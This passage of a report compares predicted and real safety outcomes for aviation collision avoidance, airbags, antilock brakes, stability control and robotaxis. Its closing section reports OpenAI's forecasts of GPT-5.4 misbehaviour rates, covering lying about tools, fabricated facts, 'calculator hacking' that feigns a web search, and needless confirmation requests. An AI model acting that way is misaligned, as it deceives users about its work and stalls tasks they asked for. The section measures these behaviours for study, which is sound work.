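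Analysts at EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organization, had predicted problems with this reversal logic and started looking for them in 2001. Monitoring found eight such incidents in Europe over the next few years. EUROCONTROL's *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010) estimated that this fault and a second one, in which pilots responded the wrong way to an instruction to adjust their vertical speed, would together cause one collision every 9.5 years. That rate, 7.6 collisions per billion flight hours, is more than seven times the tolerable rate for catastrophic equipment hazards. An earlier estimate had been one collision every three years.

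The factor of seven is relative to a limit rather than a prediction, and the estimate is uncertain. A narrow definition of the reversal fault would count only two of the eight incidents and cut that part of the risk to a quarter. Europe had no similar collision in the nearly eight years between Überlingen and EUROCONTROL's report. The chance of such a gap was about 7% at a rate of one collision every three years and 44% at the later estimate of one every 9.5 years, so the later estimate fits better.

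Engineers fixed both faults in version 7.1. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* tested it on more than eight million simulated encounters based on recorded US flights, including some in which one pilot ignores the instructions. The FAA had already required at least one earlier safety correction, a new version due by the end of 1994, a year after TCAS became compulsory.

Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, state that TCAS substantially reduces the risk of a mid-air collision. The faults don't contradict this, because a system can cause or fail to prevent a few collisions and still prevent many more. But the predicted risk ratio is very hard to check in service, because collisions are rare and, once nearly every large airliner has TCAS, there is no similar group without it for comparison. Kuchar also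 describes TCAS as one of several layers of protection, including the structure of the airspace, so a fall in collisions would not show how much TCAS had contributed.

### Airbags

The forecasts for airbags are much easier to check. NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1984) estimated that front airbags in all cars would save about 4,500 to 9,000 lives a year if one in eight occupants also wore a lap and shoulder belt. *Learning from the past* (Thompson, Seguí Gómez and Graham, 1998) reports that this forecast relied largely on experiments and expert judgment, and compares it with a later official estimate, based on real crashes, of about 3,000 lives a year.

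The measured benefit was therefore between a third and two thirds of the forecast. The real gap was probably a little larger, because the 1984 forecast covered only cars, while NHTSA's later figure of 3,200 lives a year covered all light vehicles, including light trucks, according to the Mercatus Center (1998).

In *Validating Benefit and Cost Estimates* (2002), the same three researchers identified the most important errors in the 1984 inputs. NHTSA had overestimated how well airbags worked and how many people would die or be injured without them, and it had underestimated how many people would wear seat belts.

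Belt use matters because an airbag adds less protection for someone who is already wearing a belt. By the time of the Mercatus Center's paper, airbags had saved roughly 3,100 people, 72% of whom were unbelted. The one-in-eight assumption about belt use became badly out of date. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015) reports that belt use had reached 86% by 2012.

Changing belt use can't explain the whole error, though. NHTSA had predicted that an airbag alone would cut an unbelted occupant's risk of death by 20% to 40%. Its analyses of real crashes in 1992 and 1994 found reductions of 11% and 10% for all drivers, belted or not. These figures can be compared using a hypothetical group of 200 drivers, half of them belted, in crashes that would kill anyone without a belt or airbag. Using the most pessimistic figures from 1984, 160 would die without airbags and 135 with them,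 a reduction of about 16%. So even the low end of the forecast was too optimistic at that level of belt use.

The forecast of lives saved also gives little information about new harms. Airbags could injure or kill children in the front seat, and the National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) describes these injuries and deaths as the acute phase of the airbag problem that NHTSA administrator Ricardo Martinez had to handle. Thompson and colleagues still consider airbags a reasonable investment in safety, although less cost-effective than the 1984 figures implied, so an error of a factor of two or three did not reverse the decision.

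### Antilock brakes

Antilock brakes (ABS) release and reapply the brakes many times a second to stop the wheels from locking, so the driver can steer while braking. *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009) reports that NHTSA tested 14 vehicles with four-wheel ABS on an Ohio track between 1988 and 1991. None swung out of line in 494 straight stops with ABS on. With ABS off, they swung out of line in 72 of 88 stops on one slippery surface. ABS also shortened stopping distances by 14% on wet pavement and 5% on dry concrete, but lengthened them by 28% on gravel.

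*Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* (Evans, 1998) notes that a German study used past crash data to predict that fitting ABS to every car would cut severe crashes by 10% to 15%. Using US crash data from 1995 to 2007, Kahane and Dang estimated that ABS reduced cars' involvement in fatal crashes by only 1%, about a tenth of the predicted benefit. Their 90% interval ran from a 2% increase to a 4% reduction, so ABS may have had no benefit. The two studies covered different countries and crash severities, but that probably doesn't explain so large a gap.

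ABS did have an effect, but the changes canceled out.

| Fatal crashes of cars with ABS | 1989–1993 | 1995–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Running off the road | 28% more | 9% more |
| Hitting pedestrians, cyclists or animals | 27% fewer | 13% fewer |
| Collisions with other vehicles on wet roads | 24% fewer | 12% fewer |

The categories in the two periods differ slightly. For example, the later figure in the last row includes snowy and icy roads and counts only at-fault drivers. ABS didn't save lives overall, but it was still worth having because it cut cars' involvement in crashes of all severities by 6%.

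#### Did drivers take more risks?

One explanation is that drivers with ABS felt safer and drove less carefully. The strongest evidence comes from Munich, where researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with and without ABS. They were testing risk homeostasis theory, which holds that people adjust their behavior to keep their risk at a level they accept. Evans reports that the two groups had similar overall crash rates but different types of crash. *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, a paper on the trial, identifies six ways drivers offset the benefit of ABS, including driving less attentively because they felt safer.

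Random assignment makes the Munich study better evidence than a survey of people who chose their own cars. But equal crash totals don't prove that drivers became careless, since ABS could prevent some crashes and cause others even if drivers were just as careful. Evans found that on wet roads, cars with ABS were 32% less likely to hit the car in front but 30% more likely to be hit from behind, perhaps because they stopped faster than the following driver expected. The crashes that ABS seemed to cause in Munich were also less severe than those it prevented, so it may have reduced harm there despite the equal crash totals.

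NHTSA tested whether drivers take more risks when they have ABS by lending them instrumented cars for two months, with ABS working in only one of the months. ABS had no significant effect on any measure of how they drove, though a month may be too short for drivers who rarely brake hard to learn what it can do. Later crash data also fit poorly with a large general rise in risk-taking, since at-fault collisions with other vehicles fell by 17% overall and by 37% on wet, snowy or icy roads.

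Drivers' inexperience with ABS is another possible cause of the increase in run-off-road crashes. Some early owners pumped the pedal, as they would with ordinary brakes, or let go when it vibrated. From 1995, NHTSA and the industry taught people to keep pressing, and the increase later shrank. Kahane and Dang think the teaching and the decline are probably related. However, if drivers were learning to use ABS properly, its benefits should have grown, but in the fatal-crash data they shrank too, by roughly half. Differences between the analyses may explain part of this.

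The crashes that remained suggest a mechanical cause. Fatal crashes in which a car hit a fixed object side-on rose by 30%, and by 85% on wet, snowy or icy roads. A car usually has to be sliding sideways to crash this way. ABS lets the driver steer during hard braking, but on a wet road braking may already be using most of the tires' grip, so even moderate steering can start a spin. Kahane and Dang offer this as a possible explanation and say the cause is unknown.

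### Electronic stability control

Electronic stability control (ESC) was designed to prevent such spins. It compares where the driver is steering with where the car is going, and brakes individual wheels or cuts engine power to correct the difference. It can act even if the driver does nothing, whereas ABS works only once the driver brakes.

In 2007, NHTSA required electronic stability control (ESC) in new cars from 2011. That year it also estimated the system's benefit, using data on crashes up to 2004 involving cars that already had ESC. It published updated results in 2011.

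| Reduction in crash involvement | 2007 estimate | 2011 result | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal crashes, cars | 14% | 23% | 1.6 |
| Fatal crashes, light trucks and vans | 28% | 20% | 0.7 |
| All crashes, cars | 8% | 5% | 0.6 |
| All crashes, light trucks and vans | 10% | 7% | 0.7 |

The 5% result for cars was not statistically significant. For fatal crashes, the early estimate was too low for cars and too high for light trucks, and a simple average of the two was almost exactly right. Electronic stability control (ESC) also cut fatal crashes that began with a rollover by 56% in cars and 74% in light trucks and vans.

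Unlike ABS, ESC reduced fatal crashes. This is also evidence against the stronger form of the driver-adaptation theory, which holds that drivers offset any extra safety by taking more risks. Drivers may still have adapted somewhat to ABS, since they may notice it more than ESC.

### What the better predictions had in common

A narrow task makes a system's safety record easier to predict, but it doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast. ABS has one of the simplest jobs of any of these systems, yet its forecast was the furthest off. Its designers correctly predicted what the brakes would do, but the track tests used expert drivers who knew to brake firmly and steer gently, so the results provided little evidence about what a frightened ordinary driver would do.

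The ESC estimate was better because it came from ordinary drivers' crashes. Mercedes-Benz first offered ESC in 1997, a decade before the rule, so NHTSA could measure the effect before predicting it for the whole fleet. The prediction was therefore easier than the 1984 airbag forecast, which drew on much less real-world experience. But buyers had also been using ESC for years before regulators had a reliable estimate.

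Stable operating conditions matter for the same reason. An automatic landing system uses the same kind of radio beam at every equipped airport, while a driverless car encounters far more varied surroundings. The airbag forecast depended on seat belt use, which changed greatly.

The value of a human fallback is less clear. A pilot watching an automatic landing in good visibility can correct a failure, which makes long trials much safer. At Überlingen, however, the collision-avoidance system failed to prevent the crash because one crew followed the controller's instructions instead, and the 737 MAX estimates relied on pilots responding within seconds. Electronic stability control (ESC) has no comparable fallback, because drivers who have lost control can rarely do what the system does. Its estimate was still among the most accurate, partly because it didn't depend on anyone responding correctly.

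## Have self-driving cars crashed as often as their developers predicted?

Developers of self-driving cars rarely publish the crash rates they predict, so outsiders can't check most of their estimates directly. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has explained how it predicts collisions and regularly publishes its cars' crash rates, but it doesn't appear to have published a predicted rate for any software release. Its older test results allow some rough checks. If used as forecasts, they would have been too low for minor contacts and too high for serious crashes.

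### How Waymo predicts collisions

During testing, a trained operator sits behind the wheel and takes over if something looks dangerous. The takeover often prevents a collision, so the number of real collisions makes the software look safer than it would be alone. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe how Waymo estimates what would have happened without the operator:

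1. Engineers give the driving software the car's position, speed and sensor recordings from the moment of the takeover, and simulate the next few seconds.
2. They check whether the simulated car ever overlaps with the recorded position of another road user.
3. If it does, they replace that person's recorded movements with a model of how a human would have reacted, including a realistic delay and limits on braking and steering.
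4. If the two still touch, they estimate the chance of injury from the speed, the angle and what the car hit.

The third step prevents false collisions. Suppose the software would have slowed for a pedestrian on the sidewalk, but the operator took over and kept going, so the driver behind had no reason to brake. If the simulation kept that driver's recorded path, it would show a rear-end crash that a real driver would probably have avoided.

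Schwall and colleagues counted 18 real contacts and 29 simulated ones in 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, almost all driven in 2019 with an operator aboard. That is 7.7 contacts per million miles, compared with about three when only the real ones are counted. Fewer than 0.1% of operator takeovers led to a simulated contact.

The simulated crashes also differed in type from the real ones. Fourteen of the 18 real contacts were rear-end collisions, while 14 of the 15 angled collisions, the kind typical of intersections, were simulated. An operator can brake for someone who runs a stop sign but can do little about a car coming up from behind. Records of test driving with an operator therefore leave out many of the intersection crashes that driverless cars might have.

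The results depend on the model of human reactions. In one simulated crash, a driver went the wrong way down the Waymo car's lane late at night. The Waymo car stopped, and the other car hit it at 29 mph. Schwall and colleagues assumed that the driver was too impaired or tired to swerve. They used a single predicted reaction for each situation, although real drivers vary. They expected later models to change some of the outcomes.

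Waymo can also run new software on recordings of old drives. Webb, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, explain that this covers far more miles than simulating only the seconds after a takeover, but is less realistic. Once cars drive without operators, Waymo can also use the record of earlier software versions. Favaro, Victor and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Safety Outcomes*, say that a prediction for a new version combines all of these sources, in a mix that changes as the company gains experience.

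### A prediction without a published number

The predicted collision rate is one of twelve criteria that Waymo reviews before a release. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a rate per million miles at each level of severity, which reviewers compare with a human benchmark. The reviewers also consider how confident they are in the difference, whether the new version is worse than the last one, and how many miles the fleet will drive.

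Some of the other criteria cover hardware faults, cyberattacks, emergency maneuvers, traffic rules, cars that stop in bad places, and monitoring after release. Waymo doesn't combine the criteria into one risk figure, and Favarò and colleagues say this can't currently be done. Senior staff weigh them together, and a safety board decides whether to approve the release. The board can also limit the fleet's total mileage or release the software in stages, so a worrying prediction can lead to a smaller launch instead of a refusal.

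Waymo also rates individual risks and tracks any that stay above "very low" until it resolves them. It ties these ratings to collision rates, so they could in principle be tested. But the 2025 paper omits all numerical targets, on the grounds that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure.

Waymo claims in *Safe to Deploy*, a blog post about the paper, that data collected after release "validate that our predictions manifest the desired outcomes in real life". The public data show far fewer crashes than the human benchmark, which supports the claim about outcomes, but they can't show whether the predictions were accurate. Waymo's cars could have crashed twice as often as the company predicted and still have crashed far less often than human drivers. The company could settle the question by publishing its predicted crash rates for old releases, which would presumably reveal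 little about its current technology.

### Treating the 2020 figures as a forecast

The 2020 report can be roughly tested against Waymo's first million miles without anyone behind the wheel, which the company described in 2023. At the report's rate of 7.7 contacts per million miles, the cars would have had about eight contacts, but they had 20. The actual rate was 2.6 times the report's rate, with a 95% interval of about 1.5 to 4.4 after allowing for chance in both counts.

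Comparing the 2020 and 2023 counts isn't a fair test of Waymo's predictions, because the company didn't present the 2020 rate as a forecast and the counts measure different things. Most of the contacts counted in 2020 were simulated, whereas all of those counted in 2023 were actual contacts. The 2020 figures describe 2019 software on roads near Phoenix with speed limits up to 45 mph. Waymo chose not to rerun the simulations with newer software because its engineers had already used those same takeovers to improve it.

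Most of the extra contacts were also minor. Favaro and colleagues report no injuries among the 20, and only two were comparable to the crashes in a federal database limited to crashes in which at least one vehicle was towed. Differences in how often cars have minor bumps could therefore account for most of the gap.

Serious crashes are a better test. Schwall and colleagues counted eight real or simulated collisions severe enough to deploy an airbag in any vehicle involved. Waymo uses nearly the same definition in its safety data, which cover 170.7 million driverless miles up to December 2025.

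| Crashes with an airbag deployment | 2020 report | Rate per million miles | Driverless record | Rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8 | 1.3 | 48 | 0.28 |
| Intersection or angled | 5 | 0.8 | 8 | 0.05 |
| Front-to-rear | 2 | 0.3 | 21 | 0.12 |

As a forecast, the 2020 rate would have been too high by a factor of almost five (error factor 0.21, interval 0.10 to 0.45). The result is the same for Phoenix alone, where the later rate was also 0.28. Waymo's current human benchmark for Phoenix is 1.35, so someone who relied on the 2020 figures might have expected the cars to have about as many airbag crashes as human drivers, but they had about 80% fewer.

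The gap was largest at intersections, where four of the five crashes in the 2020 report were simulated. Both front-to-rear crashes were real, and the front-to-rear crash rate fell much less. This pattern could mean that the simulations were too pessimistic about other drivers. It could also mean that Waymo fixed the weaknesses the simulations exposed, in which case the simulations may have been accurate when Waymo ran them. There were too few crashes in 2020 to tell these explanations apart.

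### Which crashes would remain

Another Waymo study, *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes* by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, predicted which kinds of crash would remain. It reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, then simulated them with Waymo's software replacing one driver at a time.

When Waymo's software replaced the driver whose unexpected move started the crash, it avoided the collision in all 52 simulations. When it replaced the driver who had to react, it avoided 82% of collisions and made another 10% less severe. The remaining 8%, or about three of 39, were largely unchanged, and in all of them another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind.

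The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, later compared real crashes involving driverless Waymo cars with those involving human drivers in the same urban areas from 2021 to 2024 (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*).

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Change from human rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo car rear-ends another vehicle | 2 | 91% lower | 63% to 98% lower |
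| Another vehicle rear-ends the Waymo car | 13 | 40% lower | 65% lower to 3% higher |
| T-bone or angle | 23 | 61% lower | 41% to 74% lower |
| All crashes | 64 | 68% lower | 60% to 75% lower |

The rear-end results fit the prediction. Waymo's cars almost never ran into the vehicle in front. Other drivers also rear-ended them less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars, but this reduction was much smaller and could be due to chance. The table shows no evidence of the increase that might have occurred if the software braked unpredictably.

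However, side and angle crashes outnumbered rear-end strikes in the IIHS data. Waymo's own, larger dataset fits the prediction better. Up to December 2025, about half of its injury crashes were front-to-rear. The company recorded 57 of these, compared with 102 expected from human drivers, and ten injury crashes at intersections, compared with 262 expected. The front-to-rear figures don't show how often the Waymo car was the one in front.

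This prediction was also fairly easy to get right. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, most crashes involving self-driving test cars in California from 2014 to 2017 were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle struck the test car. Anyone who knew those crash reports could have predicted much the same pattern without reconstructing any fatal crashes. The reconstructions added an estimate of how the software would handle deadly situations, but neither dataset includes enough fatal crashes to test it. At the human rate, IIHS would have expected only about one fatal crash in the miles it studied, with about a 33% chance of none.

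### The record against human drivers

Without a published prediction, the crash record can only be compared with the human benchmark. This comparison tests the weaker claim that the cars would crash less often than people. Waymo's newest figures cover about 271 million driverless miles in five cities up to June 2026.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo crashes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
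| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | about 435 | about 78 | 82% |
| Any injury | about 1,025 | about 185 | 82% |

Waymo gives the reductions and the number of crashes avoided, and the counts here follow from those. They include crashes that other drivers caused.

The reduction has also been stable as the fleet has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* notes that Waymo researchers found 80% fewer injury crashes over the first 7.1 million miles. The reduction was 82% after almost 40 times as many miles, although the company had expanded into more cities and changed how it calculates the benchmark. A forecast that repeated the early result would have been off by only two percentage points. This is good evidence that Waymo can use its existing record to predict the next year of similar driving, but it doesn't show how well Waymo could predict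 crashes before it had that record.

#### Two ways to build a benchmark

IIHS used a simpler method. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 federal crash records and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They also removed crashes off public roads, crashes with a human driving, and events such as running over small debris. They then judged from the descriptions whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Of 736 crashes, 159 met that standard, and 64 of these involved driverless Waymo cars, which had driven about 50 million miles.

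The researchers made subjective judgments but counted doubtful cases against the self-driving cars. They compared the result with police-reported crashes involving human drivers, excluding freeways, where Waymo had no driverless service at the time.

Waymo instead starts with every alleged injury. It adjusts the human injury rate upward to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The two methods produce very different numbers.

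| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo cars, company data | Human drivers, company data | Waymo cars, IIHS | Human drivers, IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.58 | 1.98 | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 0.77 | 7.47 | 0.31 | 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 0.90 | 2.50 | 0.39 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 0.65 | 3.34 | 0 | 1.42 |
| All four | 0.71 | 3.90 | 0.28 | 1.49 |

Waymo's data run to December 2025 and the IIHS data to December 2024. The two methods give similar overall reductions, 82% and 81%, because Waymo's rates are about two and a half times as high as the IIHS rates for both its own cars and human drivers. Comparing Waymo's count of its own injury crashes with the IIHS human rate would be misleading, because it would show a reduction of only 52%.

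Waymo's benchmark crash rate for human drivers in San Francisco is almost six times the IIHS rate. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of only about 1.5. Much of the rest is probably because IIHS averages over a wide urban area, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards busy city streets. Waymo's approach seems better in principle, since its cars drive on those streets, but it makes the result depend heavily on the weighting.

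The choice of method affects which city looks best. San Francisco has the largest reduction in injury crashes by Waymo's method, at 90%. But when IIHS counted all police-reportable crashes, the reduction was 35% in San Francisco, 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles. Austin's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but that was based on two crashes, and the uncertainty interval runs from about an eighth of the human rate to almost four times it. Waymo has since driven far more in Austin and reports 80% fewer injury crashes there.

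Waymo's crash rate in one city may predict its rate in a new city better than its percentage reduction from the local benchmark does. In Phoenix, Waymo had 0.58 injury crashes per million miles, 71% below the benchmark. Applying the same reduction to San Francisco's benchmark would have predicted about 2.2 per million miles, almost three times the actual rate of 0.77. Reusing the Phoenix rate would have been much closer.

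The injury results in both comparisons may make the cars' driving look slightly safer than it is, because nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside to be hurt. Having fewer people at risk is a real benefit of driverless cars, but it isn't evidence of better driving. The drop in crashes that set off an airbag is about as large as the drop in injuries, though, so empty seats can't explain most of the improvement.

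### Failures that crash averages missed

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the company's cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. Campbell's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that one had also tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic.

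Waymo then paused all freeway rides, its second halt of the year. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the company had offered these rides in five of its 13 operating areas.

The low crash rates gave no warning of these incidents because Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, not freeways, and because crash counts leave out cars that enter construction zones without hitting anything. According to Fortune, Waymo said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. They are better seen as precursors to serious crashes, because a similar event could kill a road worker in the car's path.

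Waymo's readiness process covers traffic rules and new kinds of road. Favarò and colleagues use the expansion to freeways as an example of a change that needs extra review. Either the review missed the problem with construction zones or the company judged the risk acceptable. Outsiders can't tell which without the predicted rate of such events.

Recalls have exposed similar gaps. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an odd angle, and the software misjudged where it would go. Waymo recalled the software in February 2024. Two minor crashes barely change a crash rate averaged over millions of miles, but the same software fault caused both and affected the whole fleet.

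In December 2025 Waymo issued another recall because its cars were passing stopped school buses. Austin's school district had reported about 20 cases. Passing a stopped school bus is dangerous because children may be crossing, but it usually doesn't cause a crash. Waymo issued two more safety recalls in November 2026, and one still had no fix at the end of the month, according to Carscoops.

Crash counts also leave out harm from delays. During a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, a driverless Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026). Waymo sets internal targets for how often its cars stop where they shouldn't or hold up traffic, but it doesn't publish these either.

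An 82% drop in injury crashes is still a large benefit, even if the cars sometimes block a street. But a regulator who tracked only crashes would have learned about the problems with school buses and construction zones too late, or by luck.

### Cruise

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, also claimed that its cars were safer than human drivers. With researchers from the University of Michigan and Virginia Tech, it built a benchmark from the crash rate of human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, which was about 65 crashes per million miles, including very minor ones. In 2023 Cruise said that its cars had 65% fewer collisions than this benchmark in their first million driverless miles.

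*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared the crash rates of driverless cars and human Uber drivers in San Francisco. Waymo's cars had a lower rate than the Uber drivers and Cruise's had a higher one, but the samples were too small for a firm conclusion.

The IIHS data support the same conclusion. Teoh and colleagues found 41 crashes of driverless Cruise cars that might have been reported to the police. They didn't calculate a rate because Cruise hadn't released full mileage figures. Cruise said at the time that its cars had driven roughly 5 million driverless miles, which would put the rate at about eight crashes per million miles. That is more than three times the IIHS rate for human drivers in San Francisco and about five times Waymo's rate there.

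Some of the gap between Cruise and human drivers must come from crashes that people don't report, and from Cruise driving mostly on dense city streets. Unreported crashes can't explain the gap between Cruise and Waymo, because both companies had to file reports under the same federal order. Cruise's claim may have been accurate for minor bumps, but it was a poor guide to more serious crashes.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, partly because officials said the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, and General Motors later ended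 the robotaxi program.

Cruise recalled the software in November and estimated in its filing that, before the fix, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have recurred every 10 million to 100 million miles. Over about 5 million miles, that implies 0.05 to 0.5 expected events, or a 5% to 39% chance of at least one. The estimate is plausible, but it can't be tested against the later record because Cruise made it after the accident and fixed the software.

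The estimate also shows that a crash average would have revealed little about this fault. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers in San Francisco are involved in a crash with a serious injury or death about once every 2.3 million miles. Even at the pessimistic end of Cruise's range, dragging accidents would have happened about a quarter as often, so Cruise's cars could have kept this fault and still had a lower rate of serious crashes than human drivers.

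## Can AI developers predict how often a model will misbehave?

Unlike Waymo, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has published predicted rates for a new release alongside the rates it later measured. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often GPT-5.4 Thinking, a reasoning model released in March 2026, would misbehave in each of 20 ways. Most of the forecasts were within a factor of two of the measured rate, but assuming that the rates would stay the same as the previous model's would have been about as accurate.

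### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method is deployment simulation, and it has five steps:

1. The researchers pick random user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
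4. For each kind of misbehavior, a grader (another AI model with fixed instructions) labels every reply. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader labels replies that the new model gave to real users.

The simulation covers only one reply per conversation. Early experiments with several replies didn't noticeably improve the estimates.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each from the earlier GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Eleven of the 20 categories cover harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty or shirking, such as inventing the results of a search.

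The same grader produces the forecast and the record, so both count the same kind of event in the same unit, which was true of few of the earlier comparisons. But using the same grader can hide its mistakes. If it misses half of all lies both before and after release, a forecast that matches the record exactly will still be only half the true rate.

The record also excludes business accounts, software that calls the model directly, coding agents, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI train on their data. It counts bad replies whether or not they hurt anyone. None of its categories covers the catastrophes that developers rate in their risk reports.

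### Forecasts and outcomes for GPT-5.4

The table shows half of the 20 categories, including the largest misses in each direction. Rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
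| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | 2.2 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 0.8 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 0.7 |

The method did best at predicting how often the model would lie about tools. The simulation correctly forecast that the rate would triple, which nobody could have learned from GPT-5.2's record.

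Twelve of the 20 forecasts were too low, seven were too high and one was almost exact. Five of the underestimates were off by more than a factor of two, while the worst overestimate was off by a factor of only 1.5.

Across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, predicted and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is unsurprising, because some of these behaviors are a hundred times as common as others and their order changes little between models. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 when GPT-5.2's rates are used as the prediction instead. The median error was also about the same for both, roughly a factor of 1.5.

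#### The test against "nothing will change"

Williams and colleagues had registered this comparison in advance as their main hypothesis. They scored each forecast $p$ by how surprising it made the later count of $K$ flagged replies out of $N$:

$$\text{score} = -\frac{1}{N}\Big[K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\Big]$$

Lower scores are better. The simulation scored better than the old rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the test did not support the hypothesis (p = 0.6567). Three categories largely determined the average difference. The simulation scored much better on lying about tools and much worse on fabricated facts, which almost canceled out, and its worse score on calculator hacking then made its average worse than the old rate's.

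The simulation had a smaller error than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where they had changed less. A developer would care most about the large changes, but looking only at those categories somewhat favors the simulation, because assuming that rates stay the same has to work badly where they changed. Nobody knows before release which categories those will be.

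The researchers also compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. These tests exist only for harmful content. To turn the test results into rates, the researchers fitted a line for each category through the results of three earlier models. The simulation was more accurate in 6 of 9 categories.

The timing of the forecasts complicates both comparisons. The researchers registered the first set on March 6, before GPT-5.4 was released. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, when the model had been in use for weeks, though nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. They later found two errors in the baselines, and correcting them made both baselines stronger.

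| Forecasts | p-value against unchanged rates | p-value against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April 20, after release, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| April 20, with corrected baselines | 0.66 | 0.047 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the GPT-5.4 predictions simply as pre-registered. The April forecasts are still a real test, because the researchers made them before seeing the results and couldn't have adjusted them to match. But the only forecasts finished before release didn't significantly beat either baseline, and Williams and colleagues say the final result against difficult prompts should not count as confirmation.

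#### Up or down?

A developer may only need to know whether a problem will get better or worse. For harmful content, 13 rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5 across the three releases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so for 7 (54%). Across all 20 categories, including those with no difficult prompts for comparison, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of such changes.

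The 13 cases are a small sample, and only four concern GPT-5.4. The researchers worked out the other nine in retrospect. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses involved extremism, where no model had produced a bad reply, so the prompts predicted no change. When the smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the prompts in 16. The simulation was probably better, but by less than the headline figures suggest.

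### Why the calculator forecast failed

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that the rate of calculator hacking would fall by 85% from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, but the rate more than tripled.

A forecast like this can fail because the simulation is unrealistic or because people start using the new model differently. Williams and colleagues separated the two causes by running GPT-5.4 on two sets of conversations:

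- They replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 and compared the result with its real record. The model and the users' messages came from the same deployment, so any gap had to come from the simulation.
- They compared that replay with GPT-5.4's replies to the older GPT-5.2 conversations. The simulation was identical, so any gap had to come from changes in use.

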